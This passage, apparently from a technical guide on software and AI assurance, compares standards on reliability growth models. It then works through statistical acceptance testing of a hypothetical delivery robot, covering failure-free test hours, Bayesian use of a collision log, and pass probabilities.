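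Standards disagree about growth models. ED-153, a European guideline for ground-based air traffic software, accepts a year of failure-free service at its second-highest assurance level, but does not let applicants use a reliability model to argue that the period was long enough. The nuclear task force recommends statistical testing where practicable and also suggests considering growth models. However, it gives operating experience no more credit than a factory or site test, and only if the functions and inputs are the same. The task force applies these positions to autonomous systems and machine learning.

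None of these rules would let the maker present the 1,000 hours as the history of the frozen version, because the engineers kept repairing the robot. The log can still help the reviewer decide how much more testing to require.

### The robot's acceptance test

The estimate of 179 hours has a 90% confidence interval from 85 to 461. A log-normal approximation of that interval gives only about 70% confidence that the true mean exceeds the required 150 hours. The other two growth curves gave 288 and 329 hours, so all three estimates meet the requirement, and past forecasts were pessimistic. But if the last release came at 800 hours, the current version has had one collision in 200 hours, and that record alone gives only 38% classical confidence that the mean is at least 150 hours.

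The frozen version must drive 449 hours without a collision to reach 95% classical confidence under the usual formula, or 241 hours to reach 80%. The reviewer can find out what the record adds by using its spread as a prior and updating that prior with the test. The table compares the results with those of a reviewer who has no record and starts with no view about the failure rate.

| Result | Bayesian confidence without the record | With the record, if it fully applies |
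|---|---|---|
| No test yet | None | About 70% |
| 241 hours, no collisions | 80% | Nearly 90% |
| 449 hours, no collisions | 95% | About 95% |

The record helps after the shorter test but makes no real difference after the longer one, because ten collisions make it less likely that the robot is either very bad or nearly perfect.

The shorter test is reasonable if the town would accept 85% Bayesian confidence and the record passes all six questions. In particular, the last release should have changed little, with clean regression tests, and an independent log should confirm the ten collisions. The consequences of a mistake should also be minor, which is plausible because a separate circuit limits the robot to walking pace and the town can take it off the streets the same day.

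If the last change was a retrained vision model, the 70% no longer describes the frozen version and the reviewer should require 449 hours. The same applies if hours are missing from the record, if the maker changed the scoring and cannot rescore old runs, or if the forecasts were too optimistic. A record with these faults might justify a longer test, because it gives the reviewer reason to trust the maker less.

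The shorter test would save little time for this robot. Ten robots driving ten hours a day would finish the 241-hour test in about two and a half days and the 449-hour test in about four and a half. The town should ask for the longer test unless each hour is expensive, for example because the town has to close a street. It should also spread the hours over several weeks and match them to the robot's expected use.

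Gaps that the reviewer finds should also shape the test. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes checklists for US defence programmes in which each answer leads to a test. If the developers have defined the hardware's limits, testers test it up to those limits. Otherwise, they test it until it fails. If there is no procedure for replacing the AI model, testers ask for a demonstration during live testing. Similarly, if the robot's log contains no driving in snow, the town can require a snow test or restrict the licence to other weather.

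Like the 299-run test, either failure-free test would reject many acceptable robots. If the true mean is 179 hours, the robot has a 26% chance of passing the shorter test and an 8% chance of passing the longer one. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a true mean of about 350 hours for the shorter test or 650 hours for the longer one.

The town could also allow one collision in 449 hours, which gives the same 80% classical confidence as 241 hours without any. But it has to choose one rule before the test starts. If it accepts a robot that passes either rule, a robot with a true mean of exactly 150 hours between collisions has a 28% chance of acceptance instead of 20%.

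If the robot fails and the engineers repair it, the repaired robot is a new version and its test starts again from zero.
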